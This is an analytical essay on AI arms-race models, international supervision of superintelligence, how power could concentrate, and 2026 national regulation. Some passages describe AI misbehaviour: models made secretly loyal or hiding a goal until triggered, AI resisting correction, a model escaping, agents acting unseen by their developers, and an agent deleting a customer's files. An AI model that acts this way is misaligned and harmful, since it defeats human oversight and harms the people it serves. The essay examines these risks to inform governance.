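| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two throughout the table. The reason is easiest to see when no team knows anyone's capability. A small cut in safety hurts a team only if it would have won without the cut, and each of n equally careful teams has a 1/n chance of winning. A team with many rivals therefore expects to lose little by cutting safety. Setting the gain from a cut equal to the expected loss gives a safety level of μ/(en) or 1, whichever is lower.

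However, extra teams can reduce the danger if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team seldom wins against many competitors.

The teams are safest when none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close has to respond. When enmity is lower, though, the teams can be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own, as the last two columns show.

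International oversight might speed up the race if inspectors published the information they collected about capability. OpenAI released its own record of progress in perplexity, "despite its competitive sensitivity", to help establish a shared measure. Rivals can also use that record to judge how close they are. Altman and Brockman, however, complained that they don't know what safety standards other laboratories keep. An inspectorate could report on precautions and keep its findings about capability confidential, although a test of one often reveals something about the other.

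Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also get in the way of the trust that teams need to reach an agreement. Bostrom worries that rivals would not share insights about controlling AI. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, points out that they would not share insights about capability either, so safety research would suffer but progress would also slow. He could not tell which effect would be larger.

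### What a merger or a supervisor would change

Armstrong and colleagues think that encouraging teams to merge is the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. In their model, the benefit depends on which teams merge. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1, 0.8 and 0.3, know this, and have an enmity of 1. The leader's safety then equals its lead over the next team, which is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the top two merge, and the new team is only as capable as the better of them, its safety is 0.7 and the chance of disaster falls to 30%. If the second and third teams merge on the same terms, the risk doesn't change. If pooling their skills makes them more capable, the leader's lead shrinks and it becomes less safe. A joint project that includes only countries that are behind could therefore make disaster more likely.

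The paper does not include a supervisor. In a discussion on LessWrong's *ai arms race*, a reader suggested to Armstrong that a government regulator could be an extra parameter. It is easy to add one in the two-team case by supposing that a supervisor sets a minimum safety level of 0.7, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5:

| Rule | Who wins | Winner's safety | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
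|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Leader | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Minimum for the leader only | Follower | just under 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Minimum for both | Leader | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Minimum for both, but the follower cheats | Follower | just under 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

Both teams do better under a safety minimum that binds them both than under no rule. The leader even exceeds the minimum, because a follower that has to stay at 0.7 cannot catch a leader at 0.9. A minimum for the leader alone reduces the chance of disaster slightly but makes the leader lose the race, so a government would hesitate to impose one on its own companies while foreign rivals had none. The supervisor would need to check compliance because, as the last row shows, the follower does best of all by secretly breaking the rule, and a leader that expects this will break it too.

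The follower's willingness to sign also depends on enmity. At an enmity of 1, the follower gets nothing whether the leader succeeds or there is a disaster, and therefore doesn't benefit from a rule that keeps the leader safely in front. So supervision is hardest to agree on when the race is most dangerous, unless the parties also agree to share the gains.

In *International Governance of Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager compare ways of governing technologies with military uses. They conclude that self-regulation is not enough when a developer gains more from harmful conduct than it loses through other people's disapproval, which they expect with advanced AI. They consider national standards more promising, but less workable when countries undercut one another. For powerful military technologies, they find only one multilateral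 arrangement with a strong historical precedent, which is preventing the technology's spread and agreeing on norms for its use. In the nuclear case, that arrangement let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, so it is a weaker precedent for supervising the countries that lead in AI.

### Three dangers of a race between states

The only danger in the model is an unsafe winner, but Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to AGI between the United States and China would bring three dangers: being overtaken, war and loss of control.

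A government that starts a race to build superintelligence could be overtaken, and at most one side can win. This risk gives governments a selfish reason for restraint, but it would not persuade a government that believes the race has already begun.

A race would increase the danger of war by hastening the automation of warfare and leaving leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Several nations have pledged to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would do so. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch decision, and think weaker states that are losing ground might be tempted to automate.

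AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could reach different conclusions about who was stronger and both enter a war expecting to win. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage might attack to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues themselves give reasons to doubt this. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence, which is still theoretical, as science fiction, and neither nuclear power is likely to start a war over activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims, so a race would also raise tension where the two powers already risk a conflict.

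Inspectors could help by telling each side what capabilities the other has. In the race model, however, the same information could push close rivals to take more risks with safety. A supervisor would therefore need the power to enforce safety standards before it shared information about capabilities.

Their third danger, loss of control, is close to the one in the model, but Rendall and colleagues describe how the cuts in safety would come about. A race would leave less time to work out how to give AI the goals its designers intend, and would divert money and people from that work. It would also make rivals less willing to cooperate on safety research, limit public debate by encouraging secrecy, and tempt programmers to loosen restraints. Even well-meaning developers would disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious could decide the outcome for everyone. The more developers there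 are, the more likely that one will badly underestimate the risk. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead. The new condition resembles the leader's behaviour in the model, where the leader takes very little care when a rival is close and more as its lead grows.

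Both leading American companies nevertheless held back some work later in the year. OpenAI paused some of its work in September, and Anthropic delayed its next model. Anthropic is also adding a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

These pauses show that competition does not rule out restraint, but they are consistent with the model, in which a leader can give up some of its lead to improve safety. A company that kept its work on hold after a rival overtook it would be a stronger counterexample.

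Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a wider slowdown in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* quotes him calling AI's exponential growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down". *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development* (Chen, 2026) also quotes him as saying that "we owe it to humanity to try".

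*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restates the plan in three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a laboratory with much the same access as employees. Second, democratic governments and the industry would govern the pace of AI together. Third, the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and the White House accord of September recommended similar measures to other companies. The other two steps depend on governments.

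Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, asks for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists five proposals:

- compulsory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally;
- independent testing, with a government power to block unsafe models;
- embedded evaluators;
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to develop its successor;
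- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances its models further.

The proposed legal wait is four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself. This may be because a company will accept a longer delay if its rivals have to wait too. The difference could have other causes, since Amodei said that Anthropic's own delay might grow over time.

Altman and Brockman published their essay on the same day and asked other developers to act. They want shared standards that require a company to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it passes each threshold of capability. The test for the first threshold would be monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. OpenAI argues that such standards are needed so that more cautious companies do not fall behind, which is also the case for a minimum that binds both teams. Altman and Brockman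 also prefer a market in which many companies succeed to a race with one winner. Such a market would reduce enmity in the model's sense, because a company would lose less by coming second. Altman admitted that limits were "not a natural position for me" in a post quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

Amodei turns first to American lawmakers and then to an understanding with China, while Altman and Brockman turn first to the other laboratories. Both companies say they would stop in an extreme case, and neither makes this depend on what its rivals do. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and Altman and Brockman would give up superintelligence rather than human control. Each company would judge the danger for itself, however, and competition could influence that judgement. The companies' requests for rules support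 the premise that competition lowers safety, since the people who feel the pressure say they want rules to relieve it. The requests are weaker evidence for international supervision, because Amodei's five proposals are for legislation and OpenAI's essay does not say who would enforce its standards.

Commercial interests are already limiting the voluntary measures. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that laboratories have let evaluators in but not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes developers can build it safely. Only the first reason concerns competition, and a pause that covered every country would remove it. The blogger wants Amodei to say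 whether he would support such a pause, and presumes he would not.

Some American politicians would go further than either company. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Casar responded to Amodei's essay by saying that laws are better than blog posts.

### Whether China is racing

In 2024 an influential US commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China does not publicly talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and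 lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in lighter regulation. The US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

A government would have reason to hide a superintelligence programme, so its public conduct is limited evidence about it. A race can also start simply because governments expect one. Tomasik quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who discussed an intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. They agreed that the armed forces would not try to prevent one, because doing so would make it more likely that a foreign power achieved it first. If each government reasons this way about the other, they will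 race even though neither wanted to. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could push China into one. Tomasik considered whether writing about the problem might do harm, but judged the risk small because the idea was already widespread.

The companies are competing with one another whatever China does, so safety would be under pressure even without a Chinese programme. The case for *international* supervision depends much more on there being such a programme, because if every serious competitor were American, Congress could set one minimum safety standard for all of them. Foreigners' interest in the outcome would then rest on the risk to them and on who would control the result. Tomasik adds that a race between a few governments could be easier to manage than one between a dozen private developers, who might be unable to coordinate.

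### Using a lead to buy safety

A supporter of racing can accept the model and still argue that a country should race, because if the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, a country can make itself safer by getting further ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an argument of this kind in 2024. He wanted the United States to compete hard so that it could "cash in" part of its lead on safety work during the intelligence explosion. It would then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength, so his plan also ends with international oversight, but only after the United States has won.

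The arithmetic supports him only if the effort to get ahead does not also raise the enmity. Suppose a sprint increases the lead from 0.2 to 0.3, but frightens the rival and raises enmity from 0.5 to 1. The leader's safety then falls from 0.4 to 0.3. Rendall and colleagues raise further doubts about the plan. China might attack before the United States finished, and once it had finished, the United States would have to intimidate China into accepting its terms or overthrow the Chinese government. An American monopoly could also serve a dictator at home. Above all, a lead improves safety only if the leader chooses to use it for that purpose, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would have the right goals.

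The same argument can be a reason to slow down now. thezvi thinks the United States' lead over China is even longer than Amodei believes, and agrees with him that it leaves enough time for reasonable precautions. If they are right, American companies could accept stricter rules at home without losing to China, though a company that took precautions alone could still lose to another. That would make national regulation more attractive and weaken the claim that nothing can be done until every state agrees.

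### When rivalry rewards safety

Precautions often don't slow a team down, although the model assumes they always do. In the LessWrong discussion, a reader pointed out that teams have some incentive to be safe because they want their systems to work in the real world. For example, an AI agent that deletes a customer's files is both dangerous and a bad product.

Amodei argues that competition can spread good practice, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits tell him that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He accepts that competition can also lower standards, and that a company does most to raise other companies' standards when it leads, but that leading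 speeds up the whole field.

thezvi objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races at once, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence, and that the best current practices are nowhere near good enough for the second. He also suspects that some candidates praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts recruits.

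A small change to the model shows how much this disagreement matters. If each unit of safety lowers a team's score by only k units, the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/(ke). Halving k from 1 to 0.5 doubles that level, so a lead (Δ) of 0.2 at an enmity (e) of 1 allows a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. If safety has no effect on the score, or raises it, the conflict between safety and winning disappears. For faults that customers notice every week, k may well be zero or negative. But no customer will have met a flaw that appears only once a system is powerful enough to resist correction, so a company that spends a year looking for one has nothing extra to sell. Competing companies are therefore likely to make reliable products but neglect the failures that supporters of oversight fear most.

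Sharing safety methods could make precautions easier for everyone to take, even without a treaty. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues expect states to have an incentive to share solutions even with an adversary. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. These devices protected against accidents and rogue officers without making the weapons less useful to the government that owned them. A safety method that made an AI noticeably slower or weaker would be just as easy to share, but a developer in a close race would have less reason to use it.

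## Who would control a superintelligence

The third premise of the case for oversight is that whoever controls a superintelligence gains power over everyone else. How much power they gain depends on whether they have a decisive strategic advantage, which Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes as a lead big enough for complete world domination.

Building superintelligence first would not be enough to bring supremacy. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that there is no threshold at which a one-week lead is decisive. Supremacy depends on the gap in capability, so China would probably remain a great power if its AI were always nearly as good as America's. Anyone who argues that the first to build superintelligence would gain supremacy has to explain how a small gap could become a very large one.

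### How a small lead could grow

The usual explanation is that once AI can do all the work of improving AI, the first developer to reach that point speeds up before its rivals do. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites Davidson's own estimate of a 40% chance that better software alone would then bring as much progress in four months as three years brought at recent rates. At that pace, a developer with a four-month head start would have a system about as far ahead of its rival's as ChatGPT was ahead of GPT-2. The lead would grow this large only if progress did not stall for lack of chips or experiments and the rival could not copy the leader's system in the meantime.

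The same work estimates how much labour the leader could command. By 2030 the largest AI company might have enough chips for 10²³ operations per second, and estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computation as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies of it. A million is fewer than Walmart employs, but the copies would work day and night and think much faster than people.

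The leader would then have to turn its research into military power. It could design better weapons, but it would still need factories and materials to build them and forces that knew how to use them. Hacking would be quicker, because a state with superhuman hackers might disable or take over machines that its rivals had already built. The leader would have to keep that ability to itself, since a rival with the same AI could find and fix the weak points in its own systems.

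Economic growth is another route to control. If a country with a fifth of the world's output doubled its economy every year while everyone else grew by 5%, it would produce nine-tenths of the world's output in under six years. That would require robots to do most physical work and other countries to keep selling the leader what it lacked. Davidson and colleagues mention a version in which a company with a monopoly outgrows its own state and buys control of most resources, perhaps without breaking any law.

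Finally, the leader would have to use its advantage before anyone stopped it. In a scenario that Forethought admits is speculative, a project disarms every other military power without bloodshed, sabotages rival AI programmes and claims the resources of space. Both routes to dominance depend on automation greatly speeding up research. If the speed-up is only modest, rivals have years to catch up, form alliances or restrict the supply of chips.

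### Nuclear weapons as a limit

James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence would let one great power dominate another. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that no lead in AI would make it safe to invade a country that could still destroy some of the invader's cities. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet the United States, with its wealth and thousands more warheads, has found no way to remove the North Korean government or halt its weapons programme.

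To escape this limit, a state would need to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once or build a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at the same moment, without a rehearsal. If the enemy had 200 weapons and the attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all would be about 13%. Even at 99.9% per weapon, at least one would survive nearly one time in five. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who discussed the question with Luisa Rodriguez on a podcast, think that a 95% effective first strike would leave the stakes unchanged. In this example, about ten weapons would survive such a strike.

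The defender can also make the attacker's task harder. Fearon suggests decoys, command systems disconnected from outside networks, and launch plans that depend on something like a coin toss, which no intelligence could predict. A state facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle small bombs into the enemy's cities. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that avoids missile defences.

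His critics reply that countermeasures take time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that if the United States had had a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, Washington would have been tempted to strike before Moscow could spread out its forces. Military technology has so far advanced slowly enough for rivals to adapt, but automated research might end that. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that, by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth, and that countries with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures quickly.

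Fearon stresses that the leader would face delays too, because factories would have to make its new weapons and armies would have to field them. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* also finds fewer chances for superior intelligence to win decisive victories than a naive projection would suggest. Hiding a few weapons is also usually easier than finding every one. Fearon therefore seems to have the stronger argument about large nuclear powers, except in a very fast intelligence explosion, which Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree could create periods of vulnerability. He also has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the people who run a nuclear arsenal, though he thinks such an AI would create even worse problems.

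Nuclear weapons protect the nine states that have them, and perhaps their allies. Fearon accepts that AI could help an army take territory from a country without nuclear weapons. Nor do these weapons protect citizens from their own government. So even if Fearon is right, the premise about power still holds for most people, though the claim that the winner would dominate everyone becomes doubtful.

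Fearon argues that it would make little sense to race for godlike powers, because no system of accountability could be secure enough for people to trust even their own leaders with such powers. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the related argument that the beliefs which might motivate a race to superintelligence also imply that the race is extremely dangerous.

### Theft and imitation

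A lead might also disappear because somebody copies the leading model. Anyone who copies a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, has the model. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal the results and put them to better use. Rivals can also catch up without theft, because the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year, according to Davidson and colleagues, so groups with less money can often match the frontier within a year or two.

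Davidson and colleagues nevertheless expect the number of leading developers to shrink. The cost of a frontier model was rising 2.5-fold each year when they wrote, and they cite a forecast that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Stealing a model might not be enough to keep up. They estimate that automated research could make three years of progress in four months, or nine months of progress every month. At that rate, a thief who needed two months to steal a model and get it running would be 18 months behind, measured by the pace of research before automation, and would still need enough chips to run it on the same scale as its owner.

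Espionage would shorten a lead most reliably when progress is slow, which is when the lead matters least. A spy with permanent access could do better by stealing each new version. But the stolen copies would go to a rival government or a criminal group, so people who had no say over the original superintelligence would have no say over the copies either.

### When the developer becomes the government

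Forethought argues that the first project to build AGI could in effect become a world government without anyone planning it. Developers have to decide which instructions an AI should follow and who may change them. The obvious choice is the project's own board, which would then have the final say over the AGI and the systems it helps to build. If a large intelligence explosion turned AGI into superintelligence before other states could respond, the board could decide what happened to the world. It might choose to give power back, but nobody could force it to.

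Who runs a superintelligence project affects how likely it is to end up ruling. A private company is the least likely to, because its government can watch it and take it over by force. Other countries could restrain a single government by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. A coalition of governments would have fewer enemies and might include the whole chip supply chain, so outsiders would have the least chance of stopping it.

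Forethought still prefers a coalition of democracies, because a coalition would be less likely to turn into an autocracy. It also wants a temporary constitution, which members would renegotiate after a set number of years. These recommendations cover only the risk of an accidental world government.

Most of the world would be outside such a coalition. Forethought defends this partly by arguing that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. That may be a reasonable way to measure how many moral views would be represented, but it is a strange measure of fairness, because the second step gives more than seven billion people a vote. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military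 would be a good way of governing. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was still 31%.

Countries outside the project would receive major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty. Forethought fears that without these, they might steal the model, cut corners on safety or attack. But a project with a decisive strategic advantage could break any promise without penalty. Only while outsiders can still cause the project trouble can they bargain for enforceable terms, such as a right of inspection or control over something it needs. A country with no AI industry therefore has a reason to want supervision before superintelligence exists.

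### Executives, governments and factions

Supervisors would have to guard against seizures of power by a company's leaders, one government or a faction within it. Davidson and colleagues observe that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. AI could replace all of them with systems that obey one person.

Once AI had replaced the human staff who might notice, a company's chief executive could order its AI researchers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty to the next, and eventually the army would buy weapons that contained it. Researchers have built models that hide a goal until a chosen moment, so the idea is not pure speculation, but nobody has shown such a loyalty surviving through many generations.

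A faction in government could act openly at first. A president could insist that military AI put his orders above everyone else's, or a general could cite security to demand sole access to the best system. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces stayed out, so a faction might not need to control the whole army.

A government could use its superintelligence to dominate other countries while all its officials act lawfully, with the approval of its courts and perhaps its voters. Domestic safeguards would not protect foreigners from this.

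The need for international supervision depends on who would control the superintelligence. A government can restrain a company without outside help if it understands the technology and is not colluding with the company. Courts and legislatures should be the main protection against a faction, though foreign auditors could help because the faction could not dismiss or promote them. If a whole government is in control, only other states can restrain it.

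An inspectorate that tested only for loss of control could miss all these dangers, because a model that always obeys its developer's chief executive is still under human control. Inspectors would also need to know whose orders the model follows, who can use it unmonitored, and what happens when two officials give it conflicting instructions. Governments would find it particularly hard to let foreigners ask these questions about their armed forces.

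### Why partners might restrain one another

In its plan for an international project, Forethought expects coalition members to demand checks and balances because each fears that the others could leave it powerless. It adds that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want this than a leader picked at random.

The strength of this protection depends on what a would-be ruler needs. In an invented example, each of five governments has an independent 10% chance of trying to seize the project:

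| What it takes to seize the project | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|
| One government runs the project and can seize it alone | 10% |
| Five governments run it, and any one of them could seize it alone | 41% |
| Five governments run it, and three must act together | 0.9% |
| Five governments run it, and all must act together | 0.001% |

A coalition can therefore be safer or more dangerous than a single government. If every member could take over by itself, each new member would add a potential dictator. Voting rights do not protect the other members when the data centres are on one member's territory and its soldiers can occupy them, so some plans divide physical control of the model as well as votes. The figures also hold only if each government's risk of becoming authoritarian is independent of the others', and a war or a shared panic could push several towards authoritarian rule at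 once.

The Quebec Agreement of 1943 is an early example of such restraint. The United States and Britain promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent, and a joint committee, which included a Canadian, oversaw their cooperation. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members didn't know about the agreement, cut off nearly all sharing of atomic information. Britain gave up its say over the bomb's use in January 1948. The United States had the factories and the weapons, and its partners had little to withhold. Countries that supply essential chipmaking equipment would have more leverage, but they might lose it once a superintelligence could design a substitute.

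Fear of domination also protects only the members. If superintelligence made all of them rich at the expense of everyone else, none of them would have a selfish reason to object.

### One project or several

The most serious objection to a joint project is that it could concentrate power, which it was meant to prevent. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would happen if Western governments merged their AGI efforts. The merged project would have more resources than any of the projects it replaced, and no Western competitor would have both the skill to find wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. It would be under less pressure to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the US government, and the government would become less independent of the project.

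Davidson and colleagues add that outside auditors might not be able to detect secret loyalties in systems far more advanced than their own. The project's internal auditors might rely on AI that was itself disloyal. When several developers supply an army, each one's systems can monitor the others', but with a single supplier, one hidden flaw could affect every weapon. The two analyses share authors, so they do not independently confirm each other.

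The 2024 analysis concludes that centralisation is probably harmful, that its benefits seem modest, and that nobody should be very confident it would be good. China would probably speed up in response, and a single project would be harder to steal from but more tempting to attack. According to the analysis, regulation would probably reduce the worst effects of competition between Western companies, and the government could help several developers protect their models.

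This objection also applies to an international project, though somewhat differently. Foreign governments would provide political checks that a purely American project lacks. But they could not easily replace the technical checks that rival developers provide, because delegates on a board cannot tell whether a model has a hidden loyalty. If the project included every serious developer, nobody outside it would have the expertise to examine it.

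Forethought's 2026 plan tentatively favours an international project anyway, mainly because a monopoly would give the project's members time to slow down and a coalition could restrain the United States. It still lists concentrated power as a main concern when comparing the project with well-regulated private companies. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says most of this work belongs to a line of research that Forethought does not currently plan to continue, so the plan does not settle the matter.

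One reply is to keep a single project but limit what it may do. It could do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, leaving private companies to adapt its models and sell access to them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes special internal auditors, a risk team separate from the people who manage the risks, and detailed plans for responding to stolen weights and internal power grabs. But the leaders of a power grab would probably know those plans and might be able to dismiss the auditors. According to the 2024 analysis, such limits are only policy. A monopoly can stop sharing its products whenever it likes because it has no rival to lose customers to.

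The alternative is to keep several developers and supervise them all. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, which compares a dominant AI project to the corrupting ring in Tolkien's novels, suggests that several projects could remove much of the danger. The 2024 analysis offers ways to stop one of them from running away with the lead:

- a central body must approve the training of significantly more capable models;
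- outsiders oversee how the leading developer trains and uses its AI;
- the leader must sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best;
- it must sell rivals the weights of any model that took a tenth of the effective training compute of its best one.

The last rule limits the gap in capability, which makes a lead decisive. If progress became ten times faster, a rule that forced the leader to share its models after six months would allow a much bigger gap, but a limit on relative compute would not. However, "effective" compute includes gains from better software, which a supervisor could not measure without seeing the leader's most valuable secrets. The rule would also give powerful models to more groups, any of which might let them leak.

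With several developers, safety would still be under competitive pressure, and the supervisor would need to set a minimum standard that it could enforce. Whether having several developers is worthwhile depends on how someone weighs the danger of a coup against the danger of AI with the wrong goals. The 2024 analysis puts the probability of doom from AI with the wrong goals below 10%. Someone who put it at 50%, and doubted that regulators could control a race, might accept all its arguments about coups and still prefer a single project.

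Several supervised developers look like the better choice if the main worry is who would control a superintelligence. Inspectors could consult experts from rival developers and test each system against comparable ones, and they would have no superintelligence of their own to misuse. They could still create a monopoly by refusing permission to all but one developer, so developers would need a way to appeal their decisions.

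## Whether national law, one state's programme or a ban would do instead

International supervision would be hard to negotiate, and it would bring foreign inspectors into laboratories that governments regard as strategic. Few states would accept this if something simpler also dealt with the risk to outsiders, the pressure to cut back on safety, and the power of whoever controls the result.

### What national laws can compel

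The European Union has the most extensive powers. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Article 91* of the Act lets the Commission request documents and information from developers. Under *Article 92* it can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. *Article 93* goes furthest and lets it request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion.

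These powers reach developers abroad through their European customers. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the EU can fine American and Chinese companies or bar them from its market, and that the AI Office is hiring 38 more people to monitor them. These penalties would matter much less to a laboratory that sold nothing in Europe. The Act also exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a government's own superintelligence programme could fall outside it entirely.

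A more awkward gap is the Act's general exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Superintelligence might be most dangerous in that period, while its developer is training it or using it to build a successor. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but would apply them if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. On that reading, the law would take effect only after an escape, and according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, specialists doubt that the Act covers such incidents at all.

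The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents their models had caused and which had happened in Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained that companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

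American law is weaker, although most of the leading developers are American. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law. Neither law requires developers to get permission before training a model. The federal government has spent much of the past year trying to override state laws, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a Justice Department task force whose sole job is to challenge them.

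The leading federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. One of the Act's two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would stay in force, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but not by enough to override a presidential veto.

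*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, opposes a broad federal override of state AI regulation. He told the panel that states should keep authority over matters such as deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Supporters of international oversight make the same argument about risks that cross national borders.

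The US government can also slow foreign developers it has no power to inspect by restricting exports of advanced chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. But Lau and colleagues also report that by May the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, though none of the chips had shipped by then. Export controls can slow a foreign programme but don't make it safer, and the government that imposes them can lift them at any time.

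### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It asks each company for four layers of control:

- monitoring of what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether this monitoring works;
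- an external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the findings and sees that the company fixes any problems.

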